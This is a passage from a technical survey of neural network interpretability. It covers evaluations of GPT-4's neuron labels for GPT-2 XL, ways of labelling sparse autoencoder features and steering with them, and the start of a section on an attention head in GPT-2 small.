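| Morcos and colleagues | Individual units | Nothing | Overall performance | No |
| *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* | One unit | Nothing | Accuracy on each class | Yes, for some classes |

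The choice of outcome probably explains most of the disagreement between Morcos and colleagues and the two studies that looked at separate classes. It may matter less for Luo and colleagues. A place-like unit with a field in one corner of the square could be important only there, and an average over all locations would hide that. But Luo and colleagues excluded so many tuned units at once that the effect should have covered most of the square.

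Group size does not seem to explain Prince and colleagues' result, because silencing only the top 1% of face-selective units in each layer still gave a correlation of −0.54. Retraining is a more likely reason for the contrast with Luo and colleagues. Prince and colleagues also showed how much a newly fitted linear readout can recover, by using the network's units to predict activity in people's brains. When they allowed any combination of positive and negative weights, even scene-selective units predicted the responses of face-selective regions reasonably well. The matching units consistently predicted best only when the weights had to be few and positive. Prince and colleagues concluded that information can be distributed across many units without being read out in a distributed way.

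Swapping the two procedures would test this explanation. Luo and colleagues could keep their original decoder while setting the place-like units to zero, and Prince and colleagues could retrain their readout after silencing the face-selective units. If retraining explains the difference, keeping the original decoder should make the place-like units look more important than random ones, and retraining the readout should shrink the deficits from silencing the face-selective units.

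Another approach is to discourage selectivity from the start of training, so that the whole network can adapt. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) did this in *Selectivity considered harmful* because removing a unit from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They added a penalty on class selectivity to the training objective, and in a follow-up study they found that less selective networks coped better with corrupted images. This is good evidence that a network can do without much selectivity if it is trained that way, but weak evidence about the role of selective units in a network that has already learned to rely on them.

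## GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL

Prince and colleagues chose four categories and looked for units that preferred them. That approach doesn't suit a language model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, because nobody knows in advance which categories to look for, and people would need years to read the texts that activate each neuron. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to read the texts and write a short label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the scores below are mainly of historical interest, but the tests other researchers used on the labels apply to any automatic labelling method.

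### Writing and scoring a label

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describe the procedure, which went roughly as follows:

1. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on about 50,000 texts and found the excerpts that activated each neuron most.
2. They showed GPT-4 five of these excerpts, each 64 tokens long, with the neuron's activity on every token, and asked what the neuron responds to.
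3. They gave the resulting label to a simulator, which was also GPT-4, together with new excerpts. The simulator could not see the neuron's real activity and had to predict it for every token, as a whole number from 0 to 10.
4. They calculated the correlation between the predictions and the real activity.

If a is the neuron's real activity on a token, s is the simulated activity, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all the tokens, then

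score = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)² )

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activity, and a score near 0 means they are no help. The most relevant version of the score here uses five excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Most neurons are rarely active, so a handful of random excerpts would often contain no activity to predict.

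More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. In layer 10, for example, the average was 0.147.

These labels describe tuning. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, acknowledged that they leave out downstream effects. A neuron that is active on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences. (Other researchers write labels from the words that a component promotes, mostly for sparse autoencoder features.)

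Bills and colleagues also tried a more expensive score based on an intervention. They replaced the neuron's activity with the simulator's predictions and measured how much GPT-2 XL's next-token probabilities changed:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is the size of the change in the model's output when the neuron's real activity is replaced with its simulated activity, and D(average) is the size of the change when it is replaced with its average. "Language models can explain neurons in language models" mostly used the correlation between simulated and real activity instead, because it took less compute and seemed a reasonable proxy.

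Even the ablation score doesn't test a claim about the neuron's role. If the simulator predicted the neuron's activity perfectly, D(simulated) would be zero and the score would be 1, whether or not the label described the neuron's effect on the output. The intervention only gives more weight to prediction errors that affect the output more.

### Testing the best labels on new sentences

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8. They took each label to predict that the neuron would be active on every string that fits the label and on no others. To test whether the neuron was active on every fitting string, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence containing each. To test whether it was active on any others, they searched a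 large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit. They checked the results by hand and removed mistakes.

Two fractions summarise the outcome:

precision = the share of strings fitting the label that activate the neuron

recall = the share of strings activating the neuron that fit the label

Precision averaged 0.64, so about a third of the strings that fitted a label failed to activate its neuron. Recall averaged 0.50, so half of the strings that activated a neuron didn't fit its label. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. The labels did contain some information, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of zero. Among the 300, a higher score didn't go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), but the scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation to correlate.

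Some errors show what GPT-4 missed. One neuron had the label "days of the week", but it was also consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it failed to respond to did not follow "on". Another had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" but was about as active on words like "major" and "enormous". Huang and colleagues inspected 100 labels for unexpected activity and found this problem with opposites in at least six. More often, the neuron responded to a second, coherent concept unrelated to the label.

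The test was strict, because it counted any activity above zero. OpenAI had claimed only that labels scoring at least 0.8 account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". It is fair to penalise a label for ignoring weak activity only if that activity matters to the network, and in at least one image network it does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the effect on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images that most activated a channel accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth of images for 31%. One channel was strongly active on snow and skiing and more weakly active on dog-like animals, which someone looking only at its top images would have missed. Language models may differ, but one would need similar measurements to justify ignoring weak activity in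 them.

### Why a wrong label can score well

Huang and colleagues give an example of how a label can be half wrong and still get a perfect score. Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000" and that its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The five strongly activating excerpts all contain "2000", so the simulator gets them right (assuming that none of them also mentions 2001). The error can lower the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random excerpts. If a fraction p of all excerpts contain it, the chance of that is

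1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the label would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. But its precision would be only 0.5, because half the strings that fit it don't activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues caught errors like this by writing sentences for everything a label covers.

The same weakness appears with real neurons. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) made correct labels too broad by adding random inputs until each label covered twice as many inputs, which should lower any reasonable score. When they sampled inputs evenly, the correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons. When strongly activating inputs made up half the sample, as in the score that Bills and colleagues used, it fell noticeably for only 60%. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why labels with such high scores did so badly in the audit.

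A second problem with mixing strongly activating and random excerpts is that a prediction can score better than GPT-4's just by using which excerpts activate the neuron, without identifying which words in them do. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reanalysed 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, for which GPT-4's simulator had an average score of 0.160. In the released data, the five strongly activating excerpts come first. A rule that ignores the label and predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 for every other token scores 0.227. GPT-4 couldn't see the order of the excerpts, so it couldn't use this rule. Giving every token the true average activity of its excerpt scores 0.288.

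Chen also found good evidence that the labels are informative. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, scored 0.197 as a simulator when it had the right labels and 0.017 when Chen shuffled them among the neurons.

### Encoded and used

A neuron's activity can carry information that doesn't affect what the rest of the network computes. Researchers then say that the neuron encodes the information but the model doesn't use it. The neurons that respond to disparity in contrast-reversed images may be an example in the brain. The precision and recall tests can show at most that a neuron encodes a concept, so Huang and colleagues added an intervention to test whether GPT-2 XL uses it.

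They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after Y is", which a model should complete with Y + 1. To test a neuron c with a label about years, an experimenter would do the following:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record c's activity on the token "2000".
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but hold c at the recorded value on the token "2023" and let everything after it run as usual.
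3. Look at the answer. If it is 2001, then c carried the year that the model used. If it is still 2024, c did not carry it, or not by itself.

(For neurons in the later half of the network, Huang and colleagues patched the last token of the prompt instead.)

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which such a patch gives the expected answer. In the notation used for the toy networks, with b as the prompt that receives the patch and s as the prompt that supplies it, a pair counts as a success if

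y(b; c ← c(s)) = y(s)

where y is the model's top next token. The same definition works for a group of neurons patched together.

Huang and colleagues ran the test on six common concepts, including numbers, locations and verbs, which covered about 80,000 of GPT-4's labels. For each concept they used two tasks that GPT-2 XL could do, such as completing "The capital of Canada is", with 256 pairs of prompts per task. They patched between 1% and 100% of the neurons under study, choosing them at random, by GPT-4's labels or by activation correlation. When choosing by label, they started with the neurons whose labels matched the concept with the highest scores. For activation correlation, they started with the neurons that were most active on the concept's tokens and least active on the other tokens in the test prompts.

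Activation correlation did far better than the labels, which did about as well as random choice. Only for numbers did the labels beat random choice, and even there they remained far behind activation correlation. Huang and colleagues concluded that an engineer choosing which neurons to edit would do about as well picking them at random as using the labels.

### What the ranking condemns

Activation correlation, the method that did best, is itself a measure of tuning. It uses only which tokens make a neuron active, not where the neuron's signal goes. Neurons chosen that way had large effects on the answers, so tuning was a useful guide to which neurons mattered, although GPT-4's verbal summaries of it were not.

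The comparison was also somewhat biased against the labels. Activation correlation came from the test prompts themselves, whereas GPT-4 wrote the labels from other texts. The precision and recall test used only the best 0.6% of labels, while the intervention test drew on all 80,000, most of which probably described their neurons badly. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an accurate label would identify the neurons that matter.

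Even a perfect label could fail this test. If a neuron is equally active on every year, "years" is the right label, but patching its activity on "2000" into a prompt containing "2023" changes nothing, because the two values are the same. The neuron could still have a role, such as making the model answer with a year instead of a word. Huang and colleagues drew both prompts in each pair from the same concept, so their patches tested whether neurons carry information about *which* year or city the prompt contains, but not whether they register that it contains one.

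### Are single neurons the wrong unit?

Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer as expected, though patching many neurons did. In the first layer, 80% of the effect came from the 20% of neurons with the highest activation correlation, which in GPT-2 XL is more than 1,000 neurons. In the middle and later layers, they had to patch several consecutive layers together to get an effect. They suggested that individual neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, because a model can spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for several concepts.

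Bills and colleagues had already found similar evidence by searching layer 10 for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could describe well. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. But the search adjusted each direction to raise its score, so some of the gain was guaranteed, and the excerpts used for scoring again included strongly activating ones.

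The failure of single-neuron patches is weaker evidence than it seems, because interchange intervention accuracy is all or nothing. If patching a neuron raises the logit for 2001 a little but 2024 still has the highest logit, the patch counts as a failure even though the neuron contributed. Similarly, zeroing h2 in the OR network changed the output but not whether it was above 0.5. A thousand neurons could each add a little to the right answer and still all fail the test when patched one at a time.

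### A neuron for saying a capital

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found a single neuron with a large effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model than GPT-2 XL. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output instead of by label. Their estimate works much like Melander and colleagues' contributions.

Arora and colleagues first looked at how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The model kept almost all of its preference for the right verb form when they replaced the activity of all but about 200 neurons with averages, and lost almost all of it when they averaged out only those 200.

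They then studied questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model must get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. For this question, they found 257 neurons with large estimated effects, picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels, and sorted them into six groups with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activity by a suitable number changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

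The "say a capital" neuron with the largest estimated effect was number 8079 in layer 23. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activity by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 of their questions. In most of them, this change alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This suggests that the model still identifies the state but doesn't go on to name its capital.

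The neuron's automatic label was *the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals*. This label describes the neuron's tuning, while "say a capital" is the researchers' hypothesis about its role. The label makes that role easy to guess, because the "is" comes just before the model has to give the capital. But a neuron with this label could have had another role, such as tracking the sentence's grammar, so the researchers needed the steering experiment to support their guess.

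This result shows that a single neuron can have a large and understandable role, so Huang and colleagues' doubts about neurons don't hold in general. But the two findings don't directly contradict each other, because the models and interventions differ. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer designs may lead models to use fewer neurons at a time. As for the interventions, the "say a capital" neuron is probably about equally active whether the question is about Dallas or Oakland, since both questions ask for a capital. Patching its activity from one question to the other would then change little, so the 2023 test would have missed this neuron.

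Arora and colleagues also found the neuron by searching for large effects, so it is weak evidence of what a typical neuron does. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), uses attribution scores to group a circuit's neurons and then automatically describes each group.

The labels in the 2026 study came from a more recent method, which generates 20 candidates per neuron and keeps the one that best helps a specially trained simulator predict the neuron's activity. The method still missed some patterns. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 belongs to the circuit for verb agreement, and the label for its positive activity begins "words indicating qualities or categories". When Arora and colleagues read the texts that activated it, they concluded that it responds to plural nouns in several languages.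 They already knew that the neuron helped the model choose between "has" and "have", which probably made the plurals easier to notice.

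## Sparse autoencoder features that detect and features that act

A short label for a neuron is often partly wrong because the neuron responds to several unrelated things, as the 2023 audit of GPT-4's labels found. Many researchers now use a sparse autoencoder to extract learned features from a model's activity, and label those instead. Features are usually easier to label than neurons, but most of the labels still come from the texts that activate a feature. Engineers who use these labels to decide which feature to amplify are assuming that a feature promotes the same thing that activates it.

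### The two sides of a feature

A sparse autoencoder takes in a vector x, such as the residual stream at one position in the text. It converts x into a long list of feature activities, a, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

a = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · a + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The function σ sets low values to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that the rebuilt vector x̂ is close to x although few features are active at once. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, give a common version of the quantity that training minimises:

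‖x − x̂‖² + β · Σ|aᵢ|

A larger β gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. The list a is much longer than x. Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes versions with 16,384 and 65,536 features for a single layer.

Each feature has encoder weights, e, and decoder weights, d. Its activity on an input x is σ(e · x + b), and it adds that activity times d to the reconstruction. Training doesn't require e and d to resemble each other. A researcher who amplifies a feature adds a multiple of d to the residual stream, so e doesn't affect the direction of the change. But a label written from activating texts describes only what e and the layers before it respond to.

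Sparse autoencoder features differ from neurons in that the language model never computes their activations. Researchers train the autoencoder after the language model has been trained, and a wider autoencoder may split one feature into several. A claim about a feature's role is therefore a claim about what its decoder direction does when it appears in the residual stream.

### Three kinds of label

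Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared labels based on three kinds of evidence. In each case GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, turned the evidence into a short description:

- **Activating texts.** As with the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the evidence is the sentences that activate the feature most.
- **Projection onto the vocabulary.** The researchers multiply the feature's decoder weights by the model's word-scoring matrix, and list the 50 tokens at the top and the 50 at the bottom.
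- **Change in token scores.** They run the model on 32 random excerpts with the feature held at a high value, and list the tokens whose logits rise or fall most on average.

The labels from activating texts describe a feature's tuning, and those from the projection describe its outgoing weights. Only the labels from the score change describe a downstream effect, because they alone come from an intervention. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also estimated that, for all the neurons of Gemma-2 2B, the projection and the score change need about 140 and 390 times less computation than collecting activating texts.

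They then tested every label in two ways. In the input test, they gave the label to another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which generated five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature was more active on the first five, on average. In the output test, they amplified or suppressed the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two randomly chosen features. They gave the label and the three sets of text to a judge, again GPT-4o mini, which had to pick the set that came from the labelled feature and would be right a third of the time by guessing.

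The sample consisted of 40 random features per layer from each autoencoder, for a total of 4,160 for Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 for GPT-2 small. It also included 2,560 ordinary neurons from the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B. Some autoencoders described the residual stream and others the output of the neuron layers. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed, with margins of error of roughly one to three percentage points.

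| | Input test: texts | Input test: projection | Input test: score change | Output test: texts | Output test: projection | Output test: score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neuron layers | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
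| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-2 small, neuron layers | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 |

The high input scores in the last row don't mean that neurons are easier to label. If a neuron is always at least slightly active, even a useless label will pass about half the time, because one of the two averages has to be higher. A sparse feature may be inactive on all ten sentences, and then its label fails.

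Labels from activating texts did best on the input test in every row. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the other two kinds of label, from the score change and the projection, did better on the output test just as consistently, but their results support this less well. The advantage is clear for Gemma's residual stream and Llama's neurons. For Llama's residual stream, labels from activating texts did about as well as those from the score change and clearly better than those from the projection. For GPT-2's residual stream, all three kinds scored nearly the same.

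Combining the evidence worked best in most settings. For Gemma's residual stream, labels based on all three kinds of evidence scored 66.6 on inputs and 64.9 on outputs, about ten and eight points above the best single method. Joining the three finished labels instead scored 57.7 on inputs and 66.9 on outputs. Some of the gain on inputs may come from length, because a longer label gives Gemini more words to put in its sentences, and one activating token is enough. But for Llama's neurons, the projection alone beat every combination on outputs.

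### Business and war

One feature studied by Gur-Arieh and colleagues shows why a combined label can be better than either of its parts. It is active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it promotes the concept of war. They concluded that it promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An engineer who knew only what activates the feature might amplify it to get more text about business, but would get text about war. Someone who knew only its effect on the output would not expect it to be active on a report about a corporate takeover.

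The combined reading is still a hypothesis about the feature's role, because the tests checked each half separately. A direct test would set the feature to zero just after "a bidding" and measure whether the logit for "war" falls.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared two labels by hand for each of 100 Gemma features, one from activating texts and one from the projection. All of these labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the projection gave a more general version of the same concept. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects of the feature that made sense together. For example, one feature was active on references to political events and promoted words for days, weeks and months. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear connection. These figures probably overstate how often the labels agree across all features, because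 features with confusing labels were less likely to pass the tests.

A feature's effect on the output can also help find inputs that activate it. In some of Gemma's autoencoders, up to 29% of features are "dead", meaning that no text in a reference collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features and built prompts from the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream but only 9.1% of those in the neuron layers. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the start-of-text marker, which is an unusual input for a language model, so these features may rarely activate in ordinary use.

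### "Primary" and "hair"

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) asked which features are worth amplifying. They gave each feature an input score and an output score, both based on ℓ, the list of the 20 tokens the projection ranks highest for that feature.

For the input score, they took between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature was strongly active and picked out the most activating token in each. If T is the set of those tokens, then

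S_in = |T ∩ ℓ| / |T|

This is the share of activating tokens that the feature's outgoing weights also favour.

For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and greatly amplified the feature, adding ten times the highest activity that any feature had at that point. They then found the token from ℓ that the model now ranked highest as the next word. If r is its rank, p its probability and |V| the number of tokens in the vocabulary, then

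P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P(amplified) − P(normal)

The vocabulary is so large that the bracketed term is almost exactly 1 for any token ranked near the top. A high output score therefore means that amplifying the feature makes one of its own tokens a very likely next word.

The list for feature 8827 in layer 22 of Gemma-2 2B consists of forms of "hair". The feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. When Arad and colleagues amplified it by a suitable amount, the model continued "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. When they amplified it too much, the model only repeated the word.

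Feature 9508 in layer 8 has forms of "primary" in its list. Its input score is 0.822, and its output score is about 0.000005. Moderate amplification produced a sentence about a teacher, which Arad and colleagues counted as no steering effect. Strong amplification made the model repeat "school". The model was writing as if the previous word had been "primary".

A feature can therefore affect the output and still have an output score near zero. The "primary" feature has an understandable effect, but "school" isn't on its list. The input score has the same weakness. The business feature has clear tuning but would probably score close to zero, because "war" is not among the words that activate it. The input score measures whether a feature's tuning agrees with its outgoing weights, and the output score measures whether those weights agree with its downstream effect.

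A few features have high values for both scores. When Arad and colleagues amplified one for "contact", with scores of 0.867 and 0.215, the model kept writing "lenses". Amplifying one for "mission" produced "statement". Each of these words is on its feature's list, though below the main word. As with "primary" and "school", features that detect a word tend to promote what comes after it. An engineer who wants a model to discuss missions would do better with a feature that is active just before the word "mission".

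### The change with depth

Arad and colleagues scored 6,800 features, 100 chosen at random from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of both models, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. This makes sense because the early layers mostly process the words the model has just read, while the last layers mostly work on the word it is about to produce.

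Features in between scored low on both, meaning that the tokens their decoder weights favour match neither what activates them nor what they promote. Arad and colleagues suggest that such features may have intermediate roles, passing information from one stage of processing to another, which would explain why neither the input words nor the output words describe them well. But low scores are weak evidence for any particular role, because a feature that responds to a topic or a grammatical pattern, rather than to particular words, would also score low.

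### How much filtering helps

To test whether the output score predicts successful steering, Arad and colleagues amplified each feature while the model continued 50 prompts by up to 20 tokens, and counted how many tokens from ℓ appeared in each text. The average count was 0.5 to 0.6 across all features, and rose to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they discarded features with output scores below 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

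Some of this gain comes from depth, since features in the later layers averaged about 0.8 even before filtering. The test is also somewhat circular, because the output score measures whether amplifying a feature makes tokens from ℓ more likely on one prompt, and the steering test counts tokens from ℓ on 50 others. The test shows that the effect carries over to new prompts, but it does not measure how well a feature steers the model towards words outside ℓ.

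*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, provides a more independent test. It pairs written concepts with features, and a language model scores the steered text on whether it contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instructions. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a text that does badly on any one of them can't score well overall. Arad and colleagues used 1,000 pairs from two layers of Gemma-2 9B.

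AxBench had found that steering with autoencoder features worked poorly, and Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement. However, their own scores were already higher than the published ones before they filtered anything:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score for autoencoder features | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
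| Share of the total gain present before filtering | 29% | 75% |
| Share of the total gain from filtering | 71% | 25% |

Filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues think the two unfiltered scores may differ because of different sample instructions or an unstable judge, neither of which has to do with choosing better features.

This also affects the comparison with other methods. At layer 31, the filtered features scored 0.470, higher than the 0.401 of ReFT-r1, a method that learns a direction from examples of the concept. But the 0.401 comes from the original evaluation, in which autoencoder features scored only 0.140. If Arad and colleagues' procedure generally gives higher scores, ReFT-r1 might have scored higher under it too. Discarding a feature apparently also discards the concept paired with it, so the filtered average would cover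 only concepts that have a good feature, whereas the other methods were scored on all the concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.07 at both layers, far above any of these methods.

The filter's effect at layer 20 is still good evidence that choosing features by their activating texts wastes much of what an autoencoder can do. Other work supports this. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used labelled datasets instead of labels written by a language model to find features for AxBench's concepts. These features steered substantially better than the benchmark had reported, though not as well as prompting. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), several AI agents searching on their own found features that almost perfectly separated texts with a concept from texts without it, but very few of those features steered reliably.

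### Effects on one neutral prompt

The output score comes from an intervention, so it is better evidence of what a feature does than the texts that activate the feature. But Arad and colleagues measured it on a single prompt, "In my experience,", chosen because it has nothing to do with the feature. They measured Δ(x) for one x, with the feature set far above its normal range. Most features do not serve the capacity to continue that prompt. The output score is therefore also a kind of isolated description, because it leaves out the computation in which the feature is normally active.

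If the feature for business and war raises the logit for "war" only after a word such as "bidding", it would score low on a neutral prompt even though it can affect the output. The score could also be too high, because a strong push along d might produce a word that the feature never noticeably promotes at its natural strength.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) examines how much such effects vary. It uses the slope of the model's output with respect to its internal activity, much like the slope in Melander and colleagues' contributions, and concludes that a feature's causal influence depends fundamentally on context. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) addresses the problem of unnatural strength. It distinguishes being able to control the output with a feature from the model's using that feature, and tests for use only at values the feature takes on natural inputs. By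 that standard, the "hair" result is evidence only of control. Testing whether the model uses the feature would require changing it within its ordinary range on texts where "hair" is a likely next word.

### Reading roles from connections

Another way to study a feature in context is to trace its connections to other components. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) did this with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to approximate a neuron layer's output from the layer's input instead of rebuilding the vector it was given (*Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*).

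This makes the connection between two features easy to calculate. If feature j is in an earlier layer than feature i, its direct contribution to i at a given token is

aⱼ · (dⱼ · eᵢ)

where aⱼ is j's activity, dⱼ its decoder weights and eᵢ the encoder weights of i. The activity depends on the text, but the product in brackets is fixed, like the weight w2 in the XOR network.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues' first method, WeightLens, writes labels from the fixed part:

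1. It finds the tokens whose embeddings, the vectors that represent them when they enter the model, best match the feature's encoder weights, and the tokens that its decoder weights promote.
2. It finds unusually strong connections from earlier features and adds the tokens that describe those features.
3. It runs the model on the candidate tokens and keeps the ones that really activate the feature.

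WeightLens found valid tokens for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was lowest in the middle layers, where more features depend on context. The standard labels, which are based on texts that activate a feature, were also poor for the features that WeightLens couldn't describe.

The second method, CircuitLens, starts from texts that activate the feature. It traces which earlier words contributed to that activation through attention heads and which generated words the feature then helped produce. It also groups texts in which the same components activated the feature, since one feature may respond to several patterns for different reasons.

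One feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, near the middle of the model, activated on words with no obvious pattern. But the words that contributed to it through attention heads showed that the text had already mentioned the thing in question or marked it with a word like "this" or "former". A feature in layer 21 activated on certain verbs and the word "on", but it mainly helped the model produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". Someone labeling it from the texts that activated it might have called it a preposition detector.

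These descriptions are closer to roles because they name other components and a specific effect on the text. But they depend on calculated contributions, which treat attention patterns and other nonlinear steps as fixed. When Golimblevskaia and colleagues amplified single features and checked whether the output changed as the label implied, the scores were low for all methods, including ordinary labels. They attribute the low scores to redundancy, since a transcoder feature represents only part of what one neuron layer adds to the residual stream. They suggest intervening on groups of features or whole circuits instead. Until someone does that, CircuitLens's proposed roles are mostly untested. WeightLens can't be applied directly to ordinary sparse autoencoders, although CircuitLens could be adapted to them.

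### Predicting which features will steer

Researchers have also looked for properties that predict a feature's effect before anyone amplifies it. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how hard they had to push each feature to make a model refuse noticeably more requests. If B(α) is the share of 100 prompts that the model refuses when they add α · d to the residual stream, then a feature's cost is

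α* = the smallest α for which B(α) − B(0) ≥ 0.10

They first discarded features with little effect on the output, using a test like Arad and colleagues' score. For the rest, they calculated how closely each feature's decoder weights resembled those of its 50 nearest neighbours. Features that resembled their neighbours more closely needed less amplification. The rank correlation between this similarity and the amplification needed was −0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, −0.29 in layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B, and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. In the deepest layers they tested, the relationship disappeared in Gemma-2 2B and was weaker in Gemma-2 9B. Almost half the features in that layer of the 9B model never reached the threshold.

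Khan and colleagues' explanation is that steering is never perfectly targeted. If two features' decoder directions have a cosine similarity of c, pushing along one by α also pushes along the other by about α · c. When features with similar directions also promote refusal, the effects add up. How much a feature must be amplified to cause refusal therefore depends partly on which other features the autoencoder learned. Easily steered features may also have more side effects, a possibility Khan and colleagues left for later work. Their predictions rank the features but don't give the amplification each needs, and their keyword test for refusals missed more than 40% of them.

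Liu and colleagues instead used similarity between features to choose which ones to steer with. According to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), one standard way to choose them is to compare their average activity on texts with and without the desired property. Starting from the top 100 features by such statistics, Liu and colleagues kept the first 50 and drew the other 50 at random from the next hundred in the ranking. Some of these random sets steered better than the original one. They suspected that an autoencoder often splits a concept into several similar features, only some of which are active enough to rank highly. When they replaced part of the selection with features similar to the top ones, steering improved in all 24 combinations of model, task and selection method, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points.

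*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measured whether amplifying a feature has a consistent effect across contexts and how much it disturbs other features, for 300 features in each of four models. The property that best predicted clean steering differed from model to model. Someone working with a new model would therefore have to amplify a sample of its features before they could tell which property to use for ranking the rest.

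## An attention head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying

Unlike most labelling of autoencoder features, research on attention heads has often started from one narrow task and described each head by its role in that task. This description can be a poor guide to what the head does on other text.

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is a well-studied example. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads, both numbered from 0, so 10.7 is head 7 in the second-to-last layer.

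### Choosing between Mary and John

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. A simple way to solve it is to list the names so far, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

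They measured performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Wang and colleagues traced this ability to a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. When they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average on similar sentences containing three different names, 87% of the logit difference remained.

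| Class | Number of heads | What the heads do |
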